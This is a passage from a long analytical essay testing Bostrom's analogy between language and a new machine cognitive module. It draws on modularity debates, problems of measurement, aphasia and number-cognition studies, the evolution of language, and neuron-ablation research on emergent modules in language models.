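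In a 2020 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper*, Steven Pinker calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialisation. In *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, the philosopher Colombo (2013) finds both Fodor's notion of a module and the looser one unhelpful, and proposes a definition from network science, where a module is roughly a group of parts with many connections to one another and few to other parts. Researchers can look for such groups without knowing what they do. But a tightly connected group might do nothing valuable, so finding one wouldn't tell us whether it was anything like language.

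The philosopher Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that "module" is a "mongrel concept" but thinks Pietraszewski and Wertz dismiss too much. Many people on both sides of the debate use the word for a mechanism that handles a narrow range of information, and they really do disagree about whether the mind also has mechanisms that handle a broad range. Their views can lead to different predictions. For example, if people have a general ability that helps with many tasks, those who do well on one kind of test should tend to do well on others. Egeland advises researchers to say which of Fodor's features they mean and then work out what they would expect to observe.

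Bostrom could follow this advice without losing much. His argument requires only that some part of a mind do a valuable job that no part of a human mind does. It doesn't depend on whether that part is automatic or sealed off, or whether someone else would count it as twenty parts.

### The size of an advantage

The word "comparable" is harder to do without. Bostrom's claim that a gain comparable to language would make us superintelligent is nearly true by definition, so the answer depends almost entirely on how large a gain must be to count as comparable, and he gives no way to measure that.

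Suppose researchers test a machine on ten tasks and score each from 0 to 1. Module A raises the scores on three tasks from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaves the other seven unchanged. Improvement B, which might just be faster hardware, raises all ten scores by 0.15. If every task counts equally, A raises the average by 0.21 and B raises it by 0.15, so the module looks more valuable. But if the three tasks together carry a tenth of the weight, A raises the average by 0.07, while B still raises it by 0.15. A and B raise the average by the same amount when the three tasks carry about 21% of the weight.

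The machine is the same in each case, and only the weights given to the tasks have changed. People with different interests will choose different weights. A drug company, for example, might care only about the three tasks.

Taking an average is a choice as well. Suppose that all ten scores start at 0.2, that each score is the machine's chance of success at that task, and that a project needs all ten tasks to succeed. If the chances are independent, the project is about three times as likely to succeed with B as with A, even though A gives the higher average when the tasks count equally. (It would almost certainly fail either way.)

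Even if each mind had a single score, the size of a gain would depend on whether we compared scores by difference or by ratio. If apes scored 1 on some test, humans 100 and a future machine 1,000, the machine would be 900 points ahead of us and we would be 99 ahead of apes, so its lead would be about nine times ours. But our score would be a hundred times that of apes, while the machine's would be only ten times ours. The same scores could therefore be used to argue either that the machine had made another advance as large as language or that it had not.

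In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) faces this problem when he discusses an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one. He admits that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore considers only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. That rules out some strange scales, but few people have any intuition about whether to subtract or divide.

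Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An improvement that raised all ten scores by 0.3 would be better than B under any weights, because it would help more with every task. The weights matter when each improvement is better than the other at some task. A module that helped with nearly everything would therefore be much easier to compare with language than one that transformed a few fields.

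### Which humans to compare with

On some task, a person might score 0.2 unaided, 0.6 with pencil and paper, and 0.85 with a computer. A machine that scored 0.9 would lead the unaided person by 0.7 but the person with the computer by only 0.05.

Bostrom measures superintelligence against more than one human baseline. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's preliminary definition in a lecture, and it compares a superintelligence with "the best current human minds". But on page 63 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a machine that first matches an individual human and later matches all of humanity combined. He calls a machine "strong superintelligence" only when it goes far beyond the combined level. Humanity as a whole has laboratories, libraries and billions of people, so a machine could be well ahead of any individual and still be far below humanity's combined level.

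It is equally unclear what counts as the human advantage over apes. Bostrom says on the first page of his book that humans are far better than other species at thinking abstractly, communicating complex thoughts and accumulating information over generations. One person can think abstractly, but communicating takes at least two, and accumulating information takes many people over many lifetimes. If we count all of this as the value of language, we should compare it with what a population of machines could do over a long time, not with what one machine can do in its first week.

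The meaning of "human-level" also depends on price. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an earlier set of notes on Bostrom's book, points out that the term can describe a machine that does a job as well as a person at any price, or one that does so for the same price. A machine might also replace most workers because it was cheap, even if its work was worse.

Chalmers uses current human standards as his baseline and counts people with brain implants, or with minds extended by technology, as artificial. This is clear enough for his purposes, but it might put a scientist who thinks with the help of a computer on the machine's side of the comparison.

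The best baseline depends on why we want to know. If we worry that a machine might overpower us, we should compare it with people who have all their tools, because those are the people it would face. If we want to know whether a machine's mind differs from ours in kind, an unaided person is a more informative comparison, because tools can hide what a brain lacks.

### Strange intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, weights and baseline, the resulting score might not measure any real property of a mind. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no such property. They reject the linear model of intelligence, which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. People often assume this model when they expect AI to go from narrow systems to human level and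 then to superintelligence. Anyone who graphs intelligence rising over time also assumes it, because the vertical axis needs a single quantity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one model gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone could always build another that was about as plausible and gave a very different number.

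Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that human abilities are a principled standard for deciding which tasks matter. People once treated mastery of chess as a peak of human intellect, then decided it showed much less once machines had achieved it. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so their abilities could equally serve as the standard. Humans learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, and a test based on us will reward what we happen to be good at and omit abilities we lack, such as detecting electric fields in water. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure, and object only to treating one particular measure as the right one.

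They suggest calling a mind "familiar" or "strange" according to how much it resembles our own. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI's is the strangest we have met. A machine can also do familiar things in a strange way.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Engineers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Critics have concluded that such programs never really learned what the objects were. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which the programs responded consistently to features that people can't see. The programs may be recognising objects by a different method, which fails in different cases. Optical illusions lead people to make odd mistakes too, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

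So a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent, and an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do much else. An essay in The New Atlantis that defends a similar view acknowledges that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this correlation in one species needn't hold in machines.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom's idea of a machine as far above us as we are above other animals. The essay in The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who says there is no scientific evidence for ranking animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas in a single order of intelligence. If we can't rank them, it is hard to say how far above them we are, let alone what would be equally far above us.

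Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will remain better than AI systems at some things as long as those systems are built differently from us, so they think a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything is unlikely. Their argument gives only weak support for this. Suppose people score 0.5 on each of ten tasks, and a machine scores 0.55 on five of them and 0.99 on the rest. Although the machine's abilities are strangely uneven, it still beats us on all ten tasks. A different design makes uneven abilities likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the weakest of them will stay below ours.

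### Clear cases and vague edges

Bostrom admits that his concepts are vague, but he can reply that vague concepts still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how tall a person has to be to count as tall, but a seven-foot person is tall. Similarly, we don't need an exact measure to know that people are better than chimpanzees at mathematics, engineering and law. A machine with a similar lead over us in all these subjects would be a clear case.

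Unlike height, though, intelligence may not lie on a single scale. The size of furniture is a better comparison. It's unclear whether a tall, narrow bookcase is bigger than a low, wide table, but a wardrobe is bigger than a footstool in every dimension. Similarly, a machine that beat people at every task they cared about would have a higher overall score however those tasks were weighted. Bostrom's definition avoids most of the difficulty because it requires a superintelligence to be far ahead in virtually all domains of interest.

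This is a good defence of the word "superintelligence", but it works less well for the claim about modules. A single new module would probably help much more with some tasks than with others, so its value would be unusually sensitive to how the tasks are weighted.

The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related complaint, that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A module could greatly improve a machine's planning without helping it hold a conversation, so it might raise intelligence in one sense but not the others. The essay argues that Bostrom's account of rapid self-improvement needs the single quantity, because a collection of separate abilities has no overall level that could drive its own growth. A commenter replied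 that this was beside the point, since a machine could improve several abilities at once.

### An explosion without a general measure

Chalmers gave a more precise version of this reply eight years earlier. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so would start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers shows that this argument can work without a general measure of intelligence.

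He replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. Programming ability might be an example. The second, H, is anything we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. He requires only that we could reach any level of H by raising G far enough, even if the two don't rise in step.

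Suppose people create a machine with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is greater than one. The machine can then create another with at least δ times as much G as itself, and after *n* generations the newest machine has at least δⁿ times as much G as people. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations. H eventually rises too, provided the machines use their abilities and nothing stops them.

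The result depends heavily on the gains not shrinking. If the first generation gained 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines would never surpass us by more than about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he doubts that returns would diminish that quickly.

It is also unclear which abilities would rise with G. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with G than that happiness would. But he points out that G could be linked to H indirectly. For example, a machine that was brilliant at design but poor at science might still be able to build another that was brilliant at science.

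This convincingly answers the complaint that an intelligence explosion needs a single quantity called intelligence. Some measurement problems remain, since "10% better" still requires a scale, but it is easier to agree on a scale for one ability than for a whole mind. For programming, researchers could measure how long a system takes to write a program that passes a fixed set of tests.

Chalmers's argument is less useful for deciding whether a module is comparable to language. People can already program, so the capacity that amplifies itself might not be new and might not come from a module. A module could also be extremely valuable without helping its owner design anything. Of the proposed modules, the argument best fits Sotala's module for making other modules.

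### A version that someone could test

The question becomes clearer if we replace Bostrom's terms with things researchers could measure. They could test whether removing a component of a machine, with computing power and training data held fixed, greatly lowers its performance on many unrelated tasks. They could also test whether the gain from that component puts the machine ahead of people with tools.

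A component here is any part that researchers can identify and disable, so nobody has to decide whether it is a module. Fixing the computing power is meant to exclude gains that come only from more computation. Researchers would replace the component with ordinary machinery that does the same number of calculations, then see what the machine could no longer do.

They would also need to train a second machine without the component from the start. A trained machine may have come to depend on a part it could have managed without, just as someone who always uses a satnav may get lost when it breaks. And almost any machine would fail at everything if you disabled the part that reads its input. If a machine that never had the component did equally well, the component wasn't the source of the advantage.

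The researchers should choose the tasks before seeing any results. Fifty programming problems would not count as fifty unrelated tasks, because a module for code might help with all of them. The researchers should also report the gain on each task, so readers can apply their own weights. Suppose the component adds at least 0.3 to the scores on 45 of 50 tasks and makes no difference to the other five. A reader who gave those five half the total weight would still find an average gain of at least 0.15.

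The people in the comparison would have the same time and budget as the machine, and could use any tools available on a particular date except the machine itself. Without a rule like this, people could match any machine by asking it for the answers.

This version keeps much of Bostrom's idea. The gain must come from how the machine works rather than how fast it runs, must be broad, and must put the machine ahead of humans. But the version requires a "large" gain instead of one "comparable to language", because nobody can run the same experiment on language. That would mean giving people who lacked only the machinery for language the same upbringing as everyone else.

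The test also leaves out some of the most interesting possibilities. Researchers can only set tasks they can think of and mark, but the most valuable new module might let a machine solve problems that no human could state. An unrealised talent might also come from the way a whole mind is organised, and then there would be no separate component to disable.

Another difficulty is that the advantage of a new module may take a long time to appear. Someone who tested the first people with language for a month might have found slightly better hunting and much more communication, but could not have predicted writing, algebra or the steam engine from those results.

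## What language adds to human thought

Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on the value of language, but strokes, deafness and languages without number words provide partial substitutes. This evidence bears on Bostrom's argument, in which he compares the advantage a machine could gain from new cognitive modules to the advantage humans gain from language. The more language helps a person to think, and not just to share thoughts, the better that comparison fits a single machine with a new module.

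In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that people don't need language to think. They think it transformed our species by letting each generation pass on what it had learned. Among those who disagree, a few philosophers have held that all thought requires language, while others claim only that it makes some kinds of thinking easier, or that children need it to develop abilities that adults can then use without it.

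### Separate brain areas for language and reasoning

Functional MRI tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are working hardest. Researchers have used it to map what Fedorenko and colleagues call the language network, a set of connected areas in the left half of the brain. They find it in each person by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during a similar task that doesn't involve language.

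The network responds to speech, writing and sign language, and it is also active when people produce language. It responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to nonsense words. It therefore seems to handle both grammar and word meanings.

Once researchers have found a person's language network, they can measure its activity while that person does a sum. The network stays largely inactive, as it does when people solve logic problems, hold things in memory or work out what someone else believes. Other networks handle these tasks. One of them, the multiple demand network, is active during mathematics, logic and many kinds of unfamiliar problems. People also use it to understand computer code, which fits Yudkowsky's claim that human programmers have no dedicated sense for code.

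A brain scan can't show whether an active area is necessary for a task, so it helps to study people in whom that area is damaged. In one study that Fedorenko and colleagues cite, the language network responded when people thought about pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. But people with damage to the network did as well as anyone else on a similar task.

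### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In all three, the damage covered large areas of the left side of the brain. In one test, the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that event and a picture of the lion killing the man. They got 49, 32 and 38 answers right out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

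Yet each man solved 19 of 20 ordinary subtraction problems. They also did well on problems in which order matters, as it does in the grammar they had lost. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the result, just as swapping "man" and "lion" changes the meaning of the sentence. On 40 subtraction problems, some with the larger number first and some with the smaller, the men scored 40, 35 and 37.

Brackets are even more like grammar, because they put one expression inside another. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right will get 24. The three men solved 45, 52 and 43 of 64 such problems, and made the left-to-right mistake only seven times in total. One of them, who couldn't put together a clause, was asked for larger and larger numbers below a limit. He wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, then kept adding nines, so he could still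 apply a rule to its own results in arithmetic.

This is strong evidence that adults don't do arithmetic by translating it into sentences. Two of the men also had trouble with number words but handled written numerals easily, so they probably weren't silently talking themselves through the sums.

But the men still had some language. Each could match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. One had also been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics. Many people with aphasia do much worse with numbers than these men did. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reports that a high proportion may have substantial difficulty with them. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* cites several earlier groups of patients in which people with global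 aphasia, the most severe form, had the worst problems with numbers.

Fedorenko and colleagues expect some overlap of this kind because the language network lies close to areas that do other work, and a large stroke can easily damage both. So even if many patients lose both grammar and calculation, it doesn't follow that calculation depends on grammar. The three men are stronger evidence, because they show that an adult can calculate without being able to use grammar.

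The opposite pattern also occurs in some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who have intellectual disabilities but can still understand words and build sentences. Language alone doesn't seem to produce the rest of human reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that a chimpanzee given only the language modules would think like a person.

### Whether grammar and arithmetic share machinery

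Varley and colleagues offer two explanations of their results. Language and mathematics may each have their own machinery for combining symbols, or they may share machinery that the strokes cut off from words but not from numbers.

Bostrom's argument depends more on which of these explanations is right than on the scores. He wrote of "complex linguistic representations", and a bracketed sum is also built by combining symbols according to rules. If the men used shared machinery to solve it, they had kept the part of language that Bostrom cares most about and lost only their ability to connect it to English.

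Fedorenko and colleagues use "language" to mean the system that people use to produce and understand sentences, so they would not call that machinery language. They have good evidence that adults can reason without language in this sense. But someone who uses "language" for any ability to build one thought out of others could accept all their results and still credit language with most of what humans do. The brain scans are some evidence against a shared mechanism, since grammar and algebra activate different areas. But the two areas might share an evolutionary origin and therefore work in the same way.

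### What children may need language to learn

The three men had used language for decades before their strokes, so they could have learned arithmetic with its help and kept that ability after the strokes. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children acquire ideas about number, and that grammar might help them learn other systems with a similar structure.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) says that this possibility undermines the argument from brain scans. As people become expert at using language, the processing of sounds and grammar moves into separate, specialised circuits. Adults may therefore reason outside the language network with concepts they acquired through language.

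Lupyan and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the words available to people changed how well they performed. People learn a category more easily if it has a name, even when their experience is otherwise the same. Hearing a word can help them see an object that would otherwise be invisible. Interfering with their use of language makes it harder to learn rules or attend to one feature of an object. People with aphasia have similar trouble and may fail to see, for example, that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

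The evidence about understanding other people's beliefs fits the scaffolding idea particularly well. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty understanding what others believe, but adults who lose their language generally don't. We find out what people think mainly from what they tell us, so we might need language to learn that others can be mistaken but not to use that knowledge later.

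Fedorenko and colleagues give a different account of deaf children who grow up without a language. These children miss a great deal of information, so they would be expected to develop some abilities more slowly. But they can still learn mathematics, work out chains of cause and effect and come to know a lot about the world. Language and reasoning are also separate in young children's brains, at least by the age of four. However, most children have been talking for more than two years by then, so this doesn't rule out an earlier contribution from language.

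Both sides therefore agree that missing out on language does harm, but they disagree about why. Language might matter because it carries information from other people, or because words give people a way of thinking they would not have found themselves. Studies of number help separate these possibilities because the people in them are surrounded by countable things and don't need anyone to tell them how many there are.

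### Exact numbers without number words

Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) describe Susan Carey's account, in which humans share two ways of representing number with other animals. One tracks up to three things exactly, and the other gives approximate amounts for larger groups. Neither can reliably distinguish fourteen sheep from fifteen, so people who can must be using something else.

In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who could not hear Spanish, had never learned a sign language, and communicated with their own gestures, called homesigns. They had jobs and hearing friends, and they could tell, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. So they lived among people who counted, and they had plenty of reason to care about exact amounts.

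When they looked at cards showing one, two or three things, they always held up the right number of fingers. With more than three, they were right only 44% of the time, even though they could take as long as they liked. Their wrong answers were usually close to the right number. One man retelling a story about ten sheep held up nine fingers.

The homesigners did understand that larger groups have exact sizes. An experimenter put some objects in a box, used her fingers to show how many there were, and then added some, removed one or just stirred them. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number had not changed and never when it had. They knew when the answer had to be different but had no reliable way to work out the new number.

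They had the same difficulty when they didn't have to name a number. In tasks such as laying out as many counters as the experimenter had, or returning the same number of knocks on the fist, they were right 33% of the time for groups larger than three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school scored 91% and deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, and both groups counted to do the tasks. Neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains a difference that large.

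The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have a full spoken language but no number words. Researchers had translated one of their words as "one", but Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, found that speakers used it for as many as six objects when the experimenters started with ten and took them away one at a time. Frank and colleagues then showed Pirahã adults some spools of thread and asked them to put out the same number of balloons.

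| How the experimenter showed the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line, in view | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| In a line of irregular groups, in view | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a line that the experimenter then covered | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 (33%) |

When Pirahã participants could put a balloon beside each spool, they made almost no mistakes, so they must have understood that the task was to match the number exactly. They had trouble when they had to keep track of the number over time or across space. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can have the idea of an exact quantity without number words, and that the words help them keep track of one. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that English speakers performed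 like the Pirahã when the experimenters stopped them from counting.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. An earlier study by Peter Gordon found mistakes even when the objects stayed in view, though Frank and colleagues suspect this was because his batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* reports that two prominent number researchers, Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke, had doubts about the newer study. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* treats the Pirahã results as a clear case of language improving people's ability to recognise quantities above three. Part of this disagreement is about whether people who can match eight spools with eight balloons, but can't remember eight, have the concept of eight.

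The homesigner studies are also hard to interpret because the four adults lacked a whole language, not just number words. Spaepen and colleagues point out that the adults may have missed other things language provides, such as practice with rules that apply to their own results. They might also have learned exact numbers from tally marks or an abacus, without any words.

Still, a list of number words brings a large gain for such a simple invention. In the harder Pirahã tasks, people were typically off by about 15% to 20% of the number of objects. If that held for larger amounts, someone estimating a herd of 100 goats would often be wrong by 15 or more, which would make it hard to notice a theft or settle a debt. A child who can count can find the exact number.

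English speakers inherited a list of counting words that someone had to invent, and the Pirahã did not. Nobody suggests that the Pirahã lack a brain module that English speakers have. So at least some of what language adds to thought comes from what earlier people contributed to it.

### The argument from language models

In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2025) argues that powerful reasoning across many domains has appeared only in AI systems trained extensively on natural language, and not in those trained on, for example, images or games. He thinks we can learn something about human thought from this as well.

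He attributes this to how much language leaves out. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A video of a man leaving a room includes every fold in his coat, and most of those details don't affect what happens next. The sentence "He left in a rage" keeps what matters for predicting his behaviour. Inference takes much less computation when there are fewer possibilities to consider.

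Lupyan and colleagues add that people have been improving these descriptions for thousands of years. Each word records a distinction that somebody found useful, and learning such distinctions is far easier than discovering them. They also note that models often do better on difficult tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering, which is a little like a person thinking in words.

This is good evidence that language is an efficient way to store and handle thoughts. It is weaker evidence that language makes thought possible, because models learn from text that already contains the results of human thinking. Similarly, knowing that a student learned chemistry from a library wouldn't tell us how the first chemists made their discoveries. Rothschild says it is still an open question how far language shaped human abilities and how far existing abilities shaped language.

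A better test would compare machines trained on language with machines trained only on other material, on nonverbal versions of each task. Lupyan and colleagues propose this test and predict that the machines without language would do badly at analogies and at understanding other minds. A fair comparison would be difficult because nobody has a collection of videos that records as much human knowledge as the world's books do.

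Language models also bear on whether language needs a module of its own. Lupyan and colleagues point out that the transformer design behind these models has no built-in machinery for learning language, and engineers use the same design to classify images. Many linguists had thought that no system could learn a language without such machinery. Children might still need some, because they learn from a tiny fraction of the text that a model receives. But if a general learning system can acquire language from enough examples, a machine might also gain something comparable to language without anyone designing a module for it.

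### One mutation or many

If language began with one small change to the brain, it would be a strong precedent for a machine becoming far more capable after gaining one new module. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch came close to this view in *The Faculty of Language* (2002). They separated the abilities people use in speaking, such as hearing and memory, from whatever is unique to human language, and suggested that the unique part might be only recursion, the ability to apply a rule to its own results.

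The computer scientist Robert Berwick and Chomsky later defended a single-step account in *Why Only Us* (2016). They argued that a small genetic change gave one of our ancestors an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a new one. Merge can combine "chase" with "monkeys", then combine the result with "leopards", and so on without limit.

If Merge appeared in a single step, the first person to have it couldn't have used it to communicate, because nobody else would have understood what it produced. It must first have been useful for private thought, perhaps for planning. The single-step account therefore depends on language contributing directly to thinking, which makes the aphasia studies hard to reconcile with it unless Merge can survive the loss of grammar. *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull's reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, draws on Chomsky's theory to argue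 that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them.

In 2005 Pinker and the linguist Ray Jackendoff replied to Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch that language has many specialised parts besides recursion. People have to distinguish speech sounds, learn tens of thousands of words, and use devices such as verb endings to show how words are related. Pinker and Jackendoff think these parts evolved gradually by natural selection because better communication was useful. A mutation that made words slightly easier to learn could have helped people who already had a few words, even before the rest of language had evolved.

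Fedorenko and colleagues add evidence that languages are well suited to communication. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort, and related words tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13. For the same sentence, the total is 15 in the usual Japanese word order, and 20 and 22 in two mixed orders that languages rarely use.

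Chomsky has objected that a system designed for communication would not be so full of ambiguity. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful, because reusing short words means people don't have to learn longer ones. Listeners can usually tell from context whether "water" is a drink or something you do to plants. They also say that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous, so ambiguity is harder to explain if language is mainly for thinking.

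These are good reasons to think that communication has shaped the languages people speak now. They are weaker evidence about how the capacity for language began, because languages can become more efficient over generations of use without any change in the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues also avoid strong claims about origins, because a trait can evolve for one purpose and later serve another.

In a 2020 paper, *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language*, Bart de Boer and colleagues used mathematical models to test the idea that language arose in a single step. A mutation with a very large benefit is more likely to spread once it appears, but is much less likely to appear in the first place. In the models, several mutations of moderate effect were a more likely route than one with a very large effect.

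An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Even a helpful mutation usually dies out, because the first person who has it may leave few descendants. In a standard model, its chance of spreading is roughly twice the advantage it gives. Suppose that a suitable small mutation gives a 1% advantage and appears once every 100 generations, while a mutation for the whole of language gives a 10% advantage and appears once every million. The small one has about a 2% chance of spreading, so one will succeed about every 5,000 generations, and ten in a row will take about 50,000. The large one has about a 20% chance, so it will take about five million generations.

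The result depends on how rare the large mutation is, and nobody knows that. Berwick and Chomsky could argue that Merge is simple enough for a minor genetic change to produce it. They could also point out that only one lineage has acquired a full language, as we would expect if the crucial step was very improbable. But a long series of steps could be just as improbable if each was useful only in unusual conditions.

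Language could have evolved gradually, over hundreds of thousands of years, and still work as one system today. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the different parts of the language network behave much alike, and that damage to one small part usually causes no severe or lasting loss of language. Separate areas handle the sounds of speech and the movements needed to produce them. So the adult brain may have one central system for words and grammar, with more specialised areas for taking in and producing language.

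### How well language predicts the effect of a new module

Bostrom's parallel is closest if one change gave our ancestors a new way to think. A machine might then get a similar gain from one new module by itself. But gradual change seems more plausible, and there is better evidence that adults can reason without grammar than that they can't. Both points weaken the parallel.

If language is a bundle of abilities, most of them would have been little use without the others. A machine that gained one new module might be like an ape that could suddenly distinguish speech sounds perfectly but had no words to listen for. Developers could add the missing parts later, but they would then be repeating a long process of improvement rather than making a single leap.

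Fedorenko and colleagues note that other brain networks also expanded during human evolution, including those for solving problems and understanding other people. They think it more likely that these abilities and language grew together than that language drove the rest, though they admit that nobody knows. Bostrom could accept this and say that the other networks are modules too, but then a gain comparable to language alone might fall short of superintelligence.

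If the main value of language is communication, a machine with a comparable module would need others like it to talk to. The first human with a slightly better capacity for language had to wait for descendants, but a developer could make thousands of copies of the machine in a day.

Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, offer Bostrom some support. They argue that great human achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories require language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, and that many animals have all of these except complex language. On their view, adding complex language to a mind that already had the rest made an enormous difference. But they attribute much of this difference to *written* language, which let people build on the work of strangers who lived far away or had died long before. Writing is only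 about five thousand years old, and people learned to do it with the brains they already had.

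## Whether AI systems have acquired new modules

If training can produce modules that nobody designed, some large language models may already have them. Researchers can look for such modules by disabling a few hundred chosen units in a model to see what happens to its grammar, which they can't do with cells in a child's brain.

### Finding modules in a language model

Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) looked for counterparts to the separate networks the human brain uses for language and different kinds of reasoning. They gave six models 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

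Each task consisted of pairs of problems that were nearly the same but had different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers ran both versions through the model and recorded how active each neuron was. A neuron that is equally active both times can't make the answers differ. They also calculated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron became slightly more active.

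Multiplying the two numbers gives the neuron a score. Suppose its activity is 0.8 for "keys" and 0.2 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for "are" by 0.5. Its score is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A neuron that responds very differently to the two words but has no effect on the answer scores zero. The score is an estimate, because it assumes that a large change in activity has the same effect per unit as a small one. But calculating the scores takes far less work than altering more than a million neurons one by one.

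For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With sets of 1,311 neurons, two tasks would share about 300 neurons within a domain and about 76 across domains, compared with one or two for sets chosen at random.

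The researchers then used ablation to check that these neurons affected performance. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and tested the model on another, such as multiplication. While the model worked on one problem from a pair, they set those neurons to the activity they would have had on the other problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

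| Domain of the disabled neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The pattern resembles the one in people with aphasia. In one demonstration, Han and colleagues asked a model how a rubber band would change after several days in a hot car. When they disabled its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. It wrote good English but reached the wrong conclusions when they disabled its physical reasoning neurons instead.

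### Modules that resemble our own

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so the neurons might have been responding to vocabulary. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by shared neurons, and separately by measures of how similar the problems were in wording and meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the grouping by neurons scored 0.78 and the best grouping by wording or meaning scored 0.39.

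They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, compared with 24 billion to 123 billion in the six main models. GPT-2 got both problems right in 77% of the language pairs but in fewer than 10% of the reasoning pairs. Guessing would have given 25%, but GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it usually preferred the same answer to both problems. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. So the separation seems to accompany the ability to do the tasks.

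In Barrett and Kurzban's loose sense, AI systems have acquired modules. The larger models, unlike GPT-2, have specialised machinery for three kinds of reasoning, and no engineer designed it. The comparison can't show whether this machinery appears suddenly or gradually as models grow, because GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the others and Han and colleagues tested no models of intermediate size.

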